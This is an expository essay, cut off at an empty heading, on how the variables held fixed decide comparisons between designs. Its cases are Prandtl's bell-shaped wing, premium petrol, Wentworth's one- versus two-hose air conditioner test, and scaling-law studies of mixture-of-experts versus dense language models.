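The ranking of the two wings depends on what is held fixed. The bell-shaped lift distribution has 33% more induced drag than the elliptical one when only the distribution changes, but 11% less when each wing has the longest span that a fixed spar weight allows. An elliptical wing with the bell-shaped wing's longer span would have the least drag of all, but its spar would weigh 50% more.

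The span efficiency factor, $e$, is itself an all-else-equal comparison because it measures how close a wing comes to the best wing of the same span. The bell-shaped wing scores 0.75 even when it has the lower drag, so an engineer who ranked wings by $e$ would never pick it.

A designer can get most of the benefit without the full 22.5% increase in span. In Prandtl's table, which Bragado-Aldana and colleagues reproduce, a lift distribution between the ellipse and the bell gives 9% less induced drag with 8% more span. The last 14 percentage points of span reduce drag by only two more points. Beyond the bell shape, the calculated drag would keep falling slightly, but the tips would push downwards and the assumption about spar weight would no longer make sense.

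The commentary on the translation explains how to choose a wing when an aircraft has both a weight limit and a span limit. The designer first calculates the span at which a wing with a bell-shaped lift distribution uses the whole weight allowance. If that span is within the limit, the bell is the best choice. If it is too long, the designer sets the span to the limit and finds the distribution between the bell and the ellipse that uses the whole allowance. If even the elliptical distribution at that span gives a wing under the allowance, the designer should use it and leave the spare weight unused.

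### Other structural limits

Prandtl's bell-shaped lift distribution is the best answer only to his version of the problem. Jones (1950), in *The spanwise distribution of lift for minimum induced drag of wings*, fixed the bending moment at the wing's root, where it joins the fuselage, and found a 15% reduction in induced drag with 15% more span. In the 1970s, Klein and Viswanathan chose a longer wing for the same problem in *Minimum Induced Drag of Wings with Given Lift and Root-Bending Moment*. USU AeroLab's *Optimum Lift Distributions* gives later results from Utah State University for wings with a fixed stall speed, a fixed weight for everything except the wing structure, and a limit on either stress or bending. All the figures below are relative to an elliptical wing under the same limits.

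| Structural limit | Extra span | Reduction in induced drag |
|---|---|---|
| Bending moment at the root (Jones) | 15% | 15% |
| Bending moment at the root (Klein and Viswanathan) | 33% | 16% |
| Bending moment summed along the wing (Prandtl) | 22.5% | 11% |
| Bending moment and shear force summed along the wing (Klein and Viswanathan) | 16% | 7% |
| Maximum stress (USU AeroLab) | 26% | 16% |
| Maximum deflection (USU AeroLab) | 9% | 8% |

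From Jones to Prandtl to Klein and Viswanathan's later work, the benefit shrinks as the model counts more of the structure. Jones limits bending only at the root, so the rest of the spar can get heavier without penalty. Prandtl accounts for bending all along the wing, and Klein and Viswanathan also account for the material that resists *shear*, the tendency of neighbouring slices of the wing to slide past each other. Someone can therefore make a new wing's benefit look larger by leaving out part of its weight.

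Fixing the spar weight is also partly a matter of habit, because Prandtl took the allowed weight from the elliptical wing. A heavier spar permits a longer wing, which reduces drag, but lifting the extra weight adds drag. *Minimising induced drag with weight distribution, lift distribution, wingspan, and wing-structure weight* (2020) lets both the span and the structural weight vary and finds the best combination for a given load, which is close to the problem Prandtl put aside.

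Ożański (2023), in *An Improvement to Prandtl's 1933 Model for Minimizing Induced Drag*, includes the wing's own weight when calculating the bending moment. The weight pulls the wing down while the lift bends it up, so the spar has less to resist than Prandtl assumed. Accounting for this cuts induced drag by another 54% in an example that sets every physical constant to 1, but Ożański expects a much smaller improvement with real values.

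### What engineers dispute about the bell-shaped wing

The most serious objection is that a real wing has to survive gusts and hard turns as well as cruise. Bragado-Aldana and colleagues note that the early theories all limit the structural load in cruise, the same condition in which they minimise drag. The twist that gives a wing its bell-shaped distribution in cruise makes it perform worse in high-load manoeuvres, and near the speed of sound it may cause shock waves that add drag.

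The calculations also leave out most of the other drag on the wing. USU AeroLab's stress-limited solution has 33% more wing area than the elliptical wing. If friction on the wing were as large as its induced drag and grew in proportion to its area, the extra friction would be about twice the 16% saving. The net effect depends on the aircraft's speed and on how much of its drag is induced.

Prandtl's practical advice was that pointed wings are better than nearly rectangular ones, but his proof did not establish this. Taylor and Hunsaker (2020) point out in *Minimum Induced Drag for Tapered Wings Including Structural Constraints* that his assumptions correspond to rectangular wings. He assumed that the spar has the same depth along the whole wing, but a tapered wing has less room for a spar near the tip.

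These objections make the 11% doubtful as a forecast for any particular aircraft. Even so, the general claim that elliptical wings are best still holds only if the span is fixed. Bragado-Aldana and colleagues report that past studies of other distributions found no significant improvement in performance when the span was fixed.

The main reason to choose a bell-shaped lift distribution may be that it lets an aircraft turn without a vertical tail. On most aircraft, starting a turn makes the nose swing away from the turn, and pilots correct this with the rudder. A NASA team flew a wing with this lift distribution and no vertical tail, and found that the nose swung into the turn by itself. Bragado-Aldana and colleagues estimate that a vertical tail accounts for 5–10% of an aircraft's drag. The bell's 11% saving applies only to induced drag, which is part of the total, so removing the tail could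 save as much as the new lift distribution does, or more. The same researchers explain that airliners keep their vertical tails mainly for landing in a crosswind or flying with one engine out.

### Higher-octane petrol

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. The *compression ratio* $r$ is the volume before squeezing divided by the volume after. In the textbook ideal engine, efficiency depends only on this ratio and on a property $\gamma$ of the gas, which is 1.4 for air:

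$$\eta = 1 - r^{\,1-\gamma}$$

Raising the ratio from 10 to 12 increases the ideal efficiency from 60.2% to 63.0%, so the engine gets about 4.6% more work out of the same fuel.

Octane rating doesn't appear in the formula. It measures how well petrol resists *knock*, in which some of the mixture ignites by itself and can damage the engine. Higher-octane fuel lets an engineer choose a higher $r$, but pouring it into an existing engine doesn't change $r$. An engine that wasn't knocking gains almost nothing from it, but some modern engines delay the spark when they detect knock, and these may gain a little under heavy load.

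Testing premium petrol in today's cars is therefore the right way to advise today's drivers, most of whom, by that test, should buy the cheaper fuel. But a government can't use the test to decide whether to make premium the standard grade, because carmakers would respond by designing different engines. World Economic Forum (2014) quotes Raymond Speth of MIT explaining that manufacturers who know the petrol will be higher-octane can raise the compression ratio, which makes the engine smaller and more efficient.

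In an MIT thesis, *Exploring the use of a higher octane gasoline*, Chow estimated the effect on American cars and light trucks. He and his colleagues John Heywood and Speth used simulations and published results to find how much a higher compression ratio improves an engine, simulated cars with those engines, and modelled how quickly such cars would replace the old ones. By 2040, the whole fleet's fuel consumption would be 4.5% lower on petrol with a *research octane number* (RON) of 98, and 6.0% lower on 100 RON petrol.

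These are averages over all vehicles on the road, including old ones that gain nothing. Results for single engines vary more. In one study of a 1.2-litre engine, 102 RON fuel allowed a compression ratio of 12.2 and improved efficiency by 4% to 15%, depending on the load.

In a related study, Speth, Heywood, Chow and two other MIT researchers set out a timetable for the fuel change: about three years to agree on a new rating system, another three to five for carmakers to redesign their engines, and 80% of light vehicles switched to the new fuel by 2040. ENN's *MIT finds switching to higher octane fuel would reduce carbon emissions* reports that this would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 35 million tons a year and save up to $6 billion in fuel costs.

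AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, estimates that a smaller change, to 95 RON petrol and engines designed for it, would bring a smaller reduction of 3.8 million metric tons in the first year. That is compatible with the MIT figure, since few cars would have the new engines by then. But the association's members sell petrol, and it presents the proposal as an alternative to policies that force a switch to electric cars. Both estimates assume that most cars will still burn petrol. If electric cars replace many of them, a better petrol engine will save less in total, and a government choosing between the two policies has to let the type of engine vary as well.

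The method used to raise octane also matters. Ethanol resists knock well but contains only about two-thirds as much energy per litre as petrol, so a blend with 25% ethanol has roughly 8% less energy per litre than petrol alone. If the blend allowed a 6% more efficient engine, the car would use less energy per kilometre but about 3% more litres. Both figures would matter to drivers who pay by the litre.

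Fuel sellers and carmakers each achieve little by changing alone, because existing cars hardly benefit from higher-octane petrol and high-compression engines knock on ordinary petrol. Speth told MIT News that many parties would have to agree on the change, and argued that the total benefit was large enough to leave almost all of them better off.

### Needs, scarce resources and old dimensions

Designers chose the shelf's thickness, the wing's span and the engine's compression ratio for an earlier version. Holding these fixed hid most of the benefits of aluminium, the bell-shaped wing and premium petrol. The more useful comparisons held fixed what the user needs, such as the shelf's stiffness or the wing's lift, and what is scarce, such as weight.

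Anyone who chooses what to hold fixed could use that choice to pick the winner. Traditional standards in wing design guard against this by treating two wings as equivalent if they have the same span, exposed area and tip chord (the width of the wing at its tip). Bragado-Aldana and colleagues argue that this is unsuitable for bell-shaped wings, and that equivalence should depend on the properties being compared. They accept that this makes equivalence a "malleable criterion". The traditional standards are harder to manipulate, but they don't ever allow the extra span that the bell-shaped wing needs.

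A better safeguard is to set the limits before comparing the designs and to justify each limit without referring to either design. "The shelf must carry 50 kg" and "the hangar gate is 30 metres wide" are both valid reasons. "The steel one was 5 mm thick" is valid only if the shelf has to slide into a 5 mm slot.

It also helps to work out what each limit costs. With an elliptical lift distribution, a wing with 1% more span has about 2% less induced drag. If a hangar gate limits the span, the owner can compare the fuel saved by a longer wing with the price of widening the gate. If widening it is cheap, the comparison need not hold span fixed.

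## Choosing the test and the baseline: air conditioners with one hose or two

People who agree on which designs to compare still have to choose the test conditions and the baseline. In 2022, two AI alignment researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, disagreed about how much a second hose improves a portable air conditioner. Wentworth tested one, and by his measurements the two-hose version is 1.1 to 2 times as good, depending on the fan speed and the baseline.

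Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned* (2022) began the argument by claiming that a top-rated air conditioner had a serious flaw that its buyers didn't notice. Wentworth expected AI systems to have serious flaws that also go unfixed because people don't notice them. Christiano thought the air conditioner's flaw was much smaller than Wentworth claimed and that many buyers had made a reasonable choice.

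### How one hose lets hot air in

An air conditioner moves heat out of a room by heating a stream of air and blowing it outside. A two-hose unit takes this air from outdoors through one hose and returns it through the other, so it never mixes with the air in the room. A one-hose unit heats some of the room's air and blows that outside. This slightly lowers the pressure indoors, so outdoor air leaks in through gaps in the building. On a hot day this leakage, which engineers call *infiltration*, undoes some of the cooling.

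Christiano estimated the fraction of the cooling lost as

$$L = \frac{T_{\text{outdoor}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}{T_{\text{exhaust}} - T_{\text{indoor}}}$$

Each kilogram of exhaust air carries away heat in proportion to how much hotter it is than the room. The kilogram that replaces it brings in heat in proportion to how much hotter the outdoors is than the room. Dividing the second amount of heat by the first gives the loss.

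Suppose it is 85°F (29°C) outside and 70°F (21°C) inside. With exhaust at 130°F, a one-hose unit loses 15/60, or 25%, of its cooling. With exhaust at 100°F, it loses 15/30, or 50%, because a unit with cooler exhaust must blow more air outside to remove the same heat. A two-hose unit that avoided the loss would cool 1.33 times as much as the one-hose unit with 130°F exhaust and twice as much as the one with 100°F exhaust.

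### Wentworth's test

Wentworth published his plan and both men's predictions on 21 April, before he collected any data (johnswentworth, 2022, *Preregistration*). He planned to use a one-hose unit he already owned and attach a second hose made of cardboard, which was possible because the unit had separate intake vents for its two streams of air. He would run it in a closed bedroom of about 250 square feet until the temperature stopped changing, average the readings from nine points around the room, and measure how much cooler the room was than the outdoors.

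He was about 90% confident that this gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected a 25–30% loss of efficiency when cooling from 90°F to 80°F, which meant a gap 33–43% larger with two hoses.

Wentworth reported the results on 22 June in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*. The outdoor temperature was 85–88°F for most of the testing.

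| Fan speed | Gap with one hose | Gap with two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

Both predictions were too high. But Wentworth had also measured the room with the air conditioner off, and it was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors. He suggested that the room was slow to warm up, that cooler neighbouring rooms were keeping it cool, or both.

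### Three baselines for the same data

The preregistered measure counts all the coolness of the room as the air conditioner's effect, including the 13.1°F that was there without it. Adding the same amount to both results pushes their ratio towards 1. If we subtract the 13.1°F, the high-fan results become 5.6°F with one hose and 9.1°F with two, and the second hose looks much more useful.

Wentworth made a different correction. He ignored the outdoor temperature and compared only the room's average temperatures. These were 68.9°F with the unit off, 66.3°F with one hose and 63.8°F with two.

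| Baseline (high fan) | Cooling with one hose | Cooling with two hoses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 1.2 |
| Outdoor–indoor gap with the unit off | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 1.6 |
| Indoor temperature with the unit off | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 2.0 |

The last two rows differ in how they adjust for the weather. It was about 85°F outside at the end of the one-hose test and 86°F at the end of the two-hose test, but Wentworth ran the test with the unit off in the evening, when it was 82°F. The ratio is 1.6 if the idle room would have been a degree warmer for every extra degree outside, about 1.7 if it would have been half a degree warmer, and 2.0 if it wouldn't have been any warmer.

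Wentworth had not preregistered the indoor baseline. He chose it after the planned measure contradicted his original guess, and it brought the answer back to that guess. He told readers to be suspicious of the new analysis for this reason, though he still believed it was more accurate. There is a good argument for some correction, since the planned measure showed 13°F of cooling even with the air conditioner switched off. But that argument supports a ratio of 1.6 as well as one of 2.0. On low fan, subtracting the temperature gap measured with the machine off gives a ratio of only 1.3.

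Neither correction accounts for the possibility that the room's temperature was still changing. One commenter pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change, so each test should have run for longer than that. Another tried to allow for the drift with a simple equation in which the room approaches a final temperature at a rate proportional to the remaining difference. This gave a ratio of 1.9, but that figure depends on the room having warmed by 0.33°F during an hour of the one-hose test and cooled by 0.56°F during half an hour of the two-hose test. If both drifts were zero, the same equation would give 1.2.

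The choice among the three baselines affects the difference in degrees less than it affects the ratio. The second hose made the room 3.5°F cooler relative to the outdoors, or 2.5°F cooler if we compare only the indoor temperatures. Someone who wants to know how comfortable the bedroom will be can use those figures without deciding which ratio is right.

### The exhaust changed too

Adding the second hose also raised the exhaust temperature from 98–100°F to 112–119°F, probably because the hot side of the machine was now taking in outdoor air at about 86°F instead of room air at about 66°F.

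Christiano had said that a cardboard tube wouldn't affect the exhaust temperature, and his formula compares the two designs at the same exhaust temperature. In the experiment, adding the second hose made the exhaust hotter, and a machine has to work harder to push heat into hotter air. The experiment includes this drawback, which the formula leaves out. The experiment is therefore the better comparison for a buyer, who can't get the second hose without the hotter exhaust.

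The change also makes the formula hard to check against the data. With the temperatures from the one-hose test on high fan, the predicted loss is about 57%, which makes two hoses 2.3 times as good. With the temperatures from the two-hose test, the predicted loss is about 43%, which makes two hoses 1.75 times as good. Wentworth's own calculations gave a range from 1.75 to 2.8. He took this as support for his factor of two, but a range that wide would have fitted many other results.

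### Where Christiano ended up

Christiano first estimated a loss of 25–30% in a comment in April 2022. After Wentworth published the results in June, Christiano repeated the estimate, now for cooling from 85°F to 70°F, and said he had made two errors that happened to cancel out. He then added a note that humidity mattered too and raised the estimate to 35–40%. His final figure, after three corrections to the original calculation, was 40%. He gave it in a later summary of the whole argument, which Wentworth endorsed.

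The first correction lowered the exhaust temperature from the 130°F Christiano had assumed to about 100°F, which was more realistic for a room at 70°F. This doubled the estimated loss from 25% to 50%.

The second correction halved it again. In the comments on Wentworth's first post, denkenberger, who had studied the same effect in clothes dryers, explained that air constantly leaks both into and out of a building. Lowering the pressure indoors increases the leak inwards and reduces the leak outwards. If the exhaust is small compared with the natural leaks, extra outdoor air replaces only about half of it, and indoor air that would otherwise have escaped replaces the other half. In a small, tightly sealed home, the exhaust would far exceed the natural leaks, so the loss would be closer to the full amount.

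The third correction was for humidity, because the air conditioner uses some of its capacity to condense the water vapour that outdoor air brings in. Christiano estimated this as another factor of 1.5, which raises 25% to 37.5%, or roughly 40%. Denkenberger thought 35% was about right but wasn't sure that Californian air at 85°F is usually as humid as the calculation assumed.

A 40% loss means that two hoses give about 1.67 times as much cooling as one. This ratio falls between the two corrected experimental ratios, but the experiment can't confirm it. Christiano wrote in his summary that the loss was too hard to measure. Both men agreed that the preregistered comparison had understated the loss, and Christiano saw no plausible way to get a corrected figure from the data.

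### Would a real two-hose unit be better?

Wentworth tested a one-hose machine with a second hose added, but a company that wanted to sell a two-hose machine would design it differently. Several people who replied to him made this objection, including one who had developed consumer products. That commenter argued that the modified unit would be among the worst two-hose units on the market. It would lose buyers who wanted efficiency to machines designed for two hoses, and buyers who wanted one hose would never consider it.

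If a new design wins on the old design's best settings, re-optimising it can only increase its lead. This makes Wentworth's result a lower limit only if his test respects the constraints on a real product. He planned a cardboard duct about a foot square, which he estimated could carry more than ten times as much air as the unit's six-inch hose. Few people would buy an air conditioner with a duct that size. An owner of a one-hose unit listed what a narrower intake hose would require: faster air and more fan power, separate channels inside the machine, probably a second fan, and a window panel with room for two openings. All of these add cost, bulk or noise.

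Other features of the test favoured the one-hose version. Wentworth left the intake hole in the window open while testing that version, so some outdoor air may have gone straight into the machine, making it work partly as a two-hose unit. He agreed that this was plausible and that it would make one hose look better than in a well-sealed room.

A second hose would also add to the price. Wentworth found replacement hoses for about $20, compared with $300–500 for the machine, and thought the second hose would be worth buying unless the improvement was well below 30%. The product developer replied that a larger box might cost much more to ship and that even a slightly higher price can put buyers off. Wentworth answered that the company could ship the hose separately, and that even $40 would be small compared with the benefit. His figures leave out the fan, channels and window panel that a redesigned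 machine might need.

Convenience also matters. The owner of the one-hose unit knew about the two-hose design but chose one hose partly because he expected to move the machine every day and would have only one hose to reconnect. A Dutch commenter found that only 3 of 694 models at a large online shop had two hoses and concluded that the market had adapted to people who need cooling for a few days a year. The count is weak evidence against Wentworth, because we would also expect most units to have one hose if he is right that buyers don't notice the flaw.

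The more interesting comparison is with a smaller two-hose unit. One commenter who had worked on efficiency rules supposed that a second hose adds $30 to the price of a $200 unit and 25% to its cooling. The two-hose unit would then give about 9% more cooling per dollar. A buyer who needs only as much cooling as the one-hose unit provides could choose a two-hose unit with machinery 20% smaller.

Whether that saves money depends on how the price changes with size. If the whole $200 price shrinks in proportion to the machinery, the smaller unit costs $160 plus $30 for the hose, or $190. If half the price is for parts that stay the same, such as wheels and controls, it costs $210, and the one-hose unit is cheaper. The answer also depends on the size of the loss, which the experiment did not settle. With Christiano's final estimate of 40%, the machinery could be 40% smaller, and the smaller unit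 would cost $190 even if half the price stayed fixed.

A better test would also compare the two versions at the temperature the buyer wants. The bedroom reached about 66°F with one hose and 64°F with two, and some commenters saw little value in making it that cold. One proposed setting both versions to the same temperature and measuring their daily electricity use with a $30 meter. This would show how much each version costs to run for the same comfort, but the test would have to last enough days to average out changes in the weather.

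### Near the unit, across the room or through the house

Thermometer placement also affects the result. The product-review site Wirecutter had compared one machine in one-hose and two-hose mode and found little difference. But *Preregistration* notes that the reviewers measured the temperature only within six feet of the unit. That is a fair test for someone sitting beside the machine, but it can miss warm air entering on the far side of the room.

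Wentworth measured the whole room but not the rest of the home. Some of the replacement air may enter through other rooms and warm them, which matters if people are in them. Christiano argued that buyers mostly care about the room with the air conditioner, so they overestimate its value by only about 10% on average, even if the machine loses much more than that.

### The US Department of Energy rating

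The test temperatures matter even more. The US Department of Energy had to choose them when it wrote a rule for rating portable air conditioners by *seasonally adjusted cooling capacity*. According to Wentworth, who described his 2022 reading of the final rule in the comments on *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned*, the Department assumed 80°F indoors. It gave 20% of the weight to an outdoor temperature of 95°F, which represented the hottest 750 hours of the year, and 80% to 83°F, which represented typical conditions when people use the machines.

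Most of the rating therefore came from a test in which the outdoors was only 3°F warmer than the room, where infiltration does little harm. The average temperature difference, using the same weights, was 5.4°F. Christiano thought 10°F was closer to real use, but he considered the method basically reasonable. He estimated the penalty for having one hose at about 15%, based on a few published ratings.

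His formula can split that 15% into the losses at the two outdoor temperatures. If the room and exhaust temperatures stay the same, the loss is proportional to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures, so it is five times as large at 95°F as at 83°F. A weighted average of 15% then means losses of about 8% at 83°F and 42% at 95°F.

| Outdoor temperature | Loss with one hose | Cooling from two hoses (one hose = 1) |
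|---|---|---|
| 83°F | 8% | 1.09 |
| Weighted rating | 15% | 1.18 |
| 95°F | 42% | 1.71 |

If the two-hose unit costs 15% more, the one-hose unit gives more cooling per dollar at 83°F. The two-hose unit gives slightly more on the weighted rating and far more at 95°F. These figures depend on the formula and on Christiano's rough 15%, but they show how a regulator's choice of outdoor temperatures for the rating can change which design looks like better value.

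Companies that commented on the rule had a stake in that choice. Wentworth reports that makers of one-hose units wanted the rating to ignore infiltration, while electricity companies wanted tests at peak temperatures. De'Longhi, a manufacturer, warned that counting infiltration could drive one-hose units off the market. The Department replied that it had moved to more moderate test conditions since its first proposal, so infiltration would have less effect on the ratings.

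Wentworth doubted that anyone sets up a portable air conditioner to cool a room from 83°F to 80°F. But sunlight and appliances can make a room hotter than the air outside, so someone may need cooling even on a mild day. Weighting by hours of use makes sense for estimating a season's electricity bill. A person buying for heat waves needs the 95°F result, as does an electricity company that must meet demand on the hottest afternoon. Neither can get it from a combined rating, so it would help to publish the two results separately, with the assumed temperatures beside them.

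## Comparing AI designs: separate tuning, shared tests and equal cost

Studies of the same AI designs have reached opposite conclusions because they held different variables fixed. For example, a 2022 study predicted that mixture-of-experts language models would lose their advantage over dense ones at very large sizes, while a 2024 study predicted that the advantage would keep growing. The 2022 study trained every model on the same amount of text, and the 2024 study let the amount vary.

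### Dense models and mixtures of experts

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the computation per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of parameters can grow much faster than the computation per token. In some layers, the designer replaces one block of parameters with several alternative blocks, the *experts*, and adds a small *router* that picks one or a few of them for each token. A layer with 64 experts and one pick per token stores about 64 times as many parameters as the original block but needs hardly any more computation. The parameters used for a given token are called the *active* parameters.

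Researchers usually compare models by their *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Extra experts generally reduce the loss, but researchers disagree about how much they still help once the model is very large.

### Every model trained on 130 billion tokens

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models at DeepMind for *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. The mixture-of-experts models had 2 to 512 experts and used three routing methods. Every model, whatever its size, was trained on 130 billion tokens.

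Mixtures did better than dense models at every size tested, but the benefit shrank as the models grew. The researchers fitted this law to the results:

$$\log L = a\log N + b\log \hat{E} + c\,\log N \log \hat{E} + d$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of active parameters, and $\hat{E}$ is the number of experts, adjusted because the benefit tails off at very high counts and behaves differently at very low ones. Both $a$ and $b$ are negative, so more parameters or more experts reduce the loss. The $c$ term is an interaction between the two. Because $c$ is positive, adding experts helps less in a larger model.

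The slope of $\log L$ against $\log \hat{E}$ is $b + c\log N$. For the best of the three routing methods, $b$ is −0.108 and $c$ is 0.009, using base-10 logarithms. These values give the following effects.

| Active parameters | Change in loss when $\hat{E}$ is ten times as large |
|---|---|
| 100 million | −8% |
| 1 billion | −6% |
| 10 billion | −4% |
| 100 billion | −2% |
| 1 trillion | none |

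Using unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues estimated that experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters for one routing method, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

They recommended mixtures for any model with up to 1.3 billion active parameters, and the predicted crossover is about 700 times larger than that. They also warned that the crossover depends heavily on the number of training tokens and would probably move to larger models with longer training.

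One of their side experiments supports this. They trained models with 15 million active parameters for four times as long, which lowered the loss by 0.05 for the dense model and 0.07 for the version with 512 experts. Longer training helped the mixture more, so a fixed training length could put mixtures at a disadvantage.

The fixed training length of 130 billion tokens is also unrealistic at the size where the ranking reverses, because a company that could afford a model that large would have no reason to train it on so few tokens. A common rule, named after a dense model called Chinchilla, is that a given training budget produces the best model at about 20 tokens per parameter. Here, a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters gets 100 tokens per parameter, but one with 937 billion gets only 0.14.

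### Letting the training length vary

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, changed two of the conditions. They trained models on 16 to 130 billion tokens and varied the size of the experts. Earlier mixtures usually had experts as large as the block they replaced. Krajewski and colleagues split each expert into $G$ smaller ones and had the router pick $G$ times as many, which keeps the number of active parameters the same but allows more combinations. They call $G$ the *granularity*.

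Their law for mixtures is

$$L = c + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{a + g\,G^{-\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters, including every expert, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $c$ is the loss that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. They fitted a similar law, without $G$, to dense models.

They then worked out the best $N$, $D$ and $G$ for a mixture, and the best $N$ and $D$ for a dense model, at each training budget. This comparison re-optimises both designs for the same amount of computation. They predicted that a mixture trained with $10^{20}$ operations would match a dense model trained with 20 times as many. For budgets above $10^{25}$ operations, the predicted factor is more than 40.

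Krajewski and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Clark's group to training length. Mixtures can do worse than dense models when training is short, so if the length stays fixed as the models grow, both designs eventually become so undertrained that the dense one wins. Mixtures' advantage grows with model size when each design is trained for its own best length.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from their fitted law. The part of the loss that depends on training length is $30.8/D^{0.147}$ for mixtures and $26.7/D^{0.127}$ for dense models. The mixture's figure is larger only below about 1,300 tokens, roughly two pages of text. For a model with a trillion active parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, the law gives a loss of about 1.73 for a mixture with standard experts and 2.01 for a dense model. Clark's law predicts no benefit from experts at that size.

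Training length probably isn't the whole reason for the disagreement. The two groups also used different text, routing methods and equations. Clark's equation has no term for training length, and Krajewski's has no interaction between training length and the other variables. The better evidence that mixtures need longer training comes from experiments, including the one with 15-million-parameter models.

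### How far the predicted savings extrapolate

The largest mixture that Krajewski and colleagues trained had 3.7 billion parameters counting all its experts, but only about 85 million were active for each token, as many as in their largest dense model. Their formula for training compute gives about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations for their largest runs, so both headline compute savings lie outside the range they tested.

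| Predicted saving | Mixture's budget ÷ largest mixture run | Dense model's budget ÷ largest dense run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times, at $10^{20}$ operations | 5 | 100 |
| 40 times, at $10^{25}$ operations | 500,000 | 20 million |

The extrapolation is longer for the dense models because a 20-fold saving is a claim about a dense model with 20 times the budget. Krajewski and colleagues checked their law by refitting it without the fifth of the models with the lowest loss, and the coefficients barely changed. That is some support for extrapolating by a factor of five, but very weak support for extrapolating by a factor of half a million, where a small error in an exponent could change the answer a lot.

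Their comparison also used the same maximum learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, for every run, although the best rate may differ between designs and sizes. Counting operations is also different from measuring time. On their hardware, one small mixture trained fastest with a granularity of 8, because at 16 the extra routing took more time than the smaller experts saved.

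### Equal memory

A mixture has to keep all its experts in memory, even those a given token doesn't use. A comparison at equal computation ignores this extra memory, which is fine for a developer with memory to spare. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 study, examines what happens when memory is limited too. It fits a new scaling law to over 280 training runs, with models of up to 5 billion total parameters.

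If a dense model and a mixture have the same total number of parameters, the mixture has fewer active ones, which should make it worse. But it also needs less computation per token, so it can train on more tokens with the same total computation. The researchers tested this with a dense model of 1.1 billion parameters and two mixtures of the same total size, one with two experts and one with four. The mixtures needed 36% and 61% less computation per token than the dense model, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens with the same total computation.

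The mixtures reached a lower loss than the dense model over a range of compute budgets in which the dense model had already trained past its most efficient length. That condition favours the mixtures but is realistic. A developer with that much compute would prefer a larger dense model, but the memory limit rules it out.

Their law also predicts the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory, taking into account the memory a model needs while running and the computation needed to use it after training. A prediction of one expert means a dense model.

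| Training budget (operations) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| $10^{22}$ | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| $10^{23}$ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| $10^{24}$ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Dense models do better when the compute budget is large and memory is small. At two bytes per parameter, 24 GB holds at most 12 billion parameters. If the whole budget of $10^{24}$ operations went on training, a dense model of that size could train on about 14 trillion tokens, or over 1,000 per parameter. More text would probably help very little by then, so the best use of the memory is to fill it with parameters that the model uses on every token.

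Adding one limit can change which design is best, as with the aluminium beam under a low ceiling. But the entries for large budgets are extrapolations, and they assume full-sized experts. Ludziejewski and colleagues did not combine the memory limit with the smaller experts from the 2024 study.

### Separate tuning for dense models and mixtures

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. Before comparing the designs, they searched for the best learning rate and *batch size* (the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates) separately for dense models and mixtures.

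At large budgets, mixtures worked best with much bigger batches and a slightly lower learning rate. The researchers attribute this to routing, which sends each expert only some of the tokens in a batch, whereas a dense model's parameters learn from all of them. Batches that suit a dense model may therefore be too small for a mixture.

The best training length also differed. At $10^{20}$ operations, by their fitted formulas, a mixture does best with about 35% less computation per token than a dense model and about 54% more tokens. A study that trains both designs for the length that is best for the dense model will undertrain the mixtures, which is how Tian and colleagues explain Clark's result.

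Tian's group measured *efficiency leverage*, which is how many times more computation a dense model needs than a mixture to reach the same loss. Like the 2024 study, they found that this ratio grows with the budget. But it was usually below 10 at the budgets they tested, whereas Krajewski and colleagues predicted more than tenfold savings. Tian's group suggests several reasons for the difference, including the earlier study's uniform training settings and its use of a smaller fraction of the experts for each token.

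To test a prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both models were trained on a trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much computation. Their final losses differed by less than 0.01.

This test held the training length fixed, as Clark's did, but it used a trillion tokens, or about 160 for each of the dense model's parameters, so both models had enough text. The dense model improved faster at first and the mixture caught up later, so someone who stopped both runs early would have picked the dense model.

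The sevenfold saving is only in computation, and the mixture has nearly three times as many parameters to store. A developer with limited memory would want to compare it with a dense model of 17.5 billion parameters, which the researchers did not train. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

Which model scores higher also depends on the test. The mixture averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but the dense model scored higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (48.0 to 35.7), while the mixture scored higher on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test (51.8 to 35.4). The average is therefore unreliable for someone who cares about only one of these tasks.

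Clark and colleagues had seen something similar with a mixture of 32 experts and 110 million active parameters. On their own validation text, its loss matched that of a dense model with 370 million parameters. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage, it matched a dense model with 284 million, and on the Pile, a varied collection of text, it matched one with 535 million. The mixture was therefore equivalent to a dense model with between 2.6 and 4.9 times as many active parameters, depending on the test.

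### What most of these studies still hold fixed

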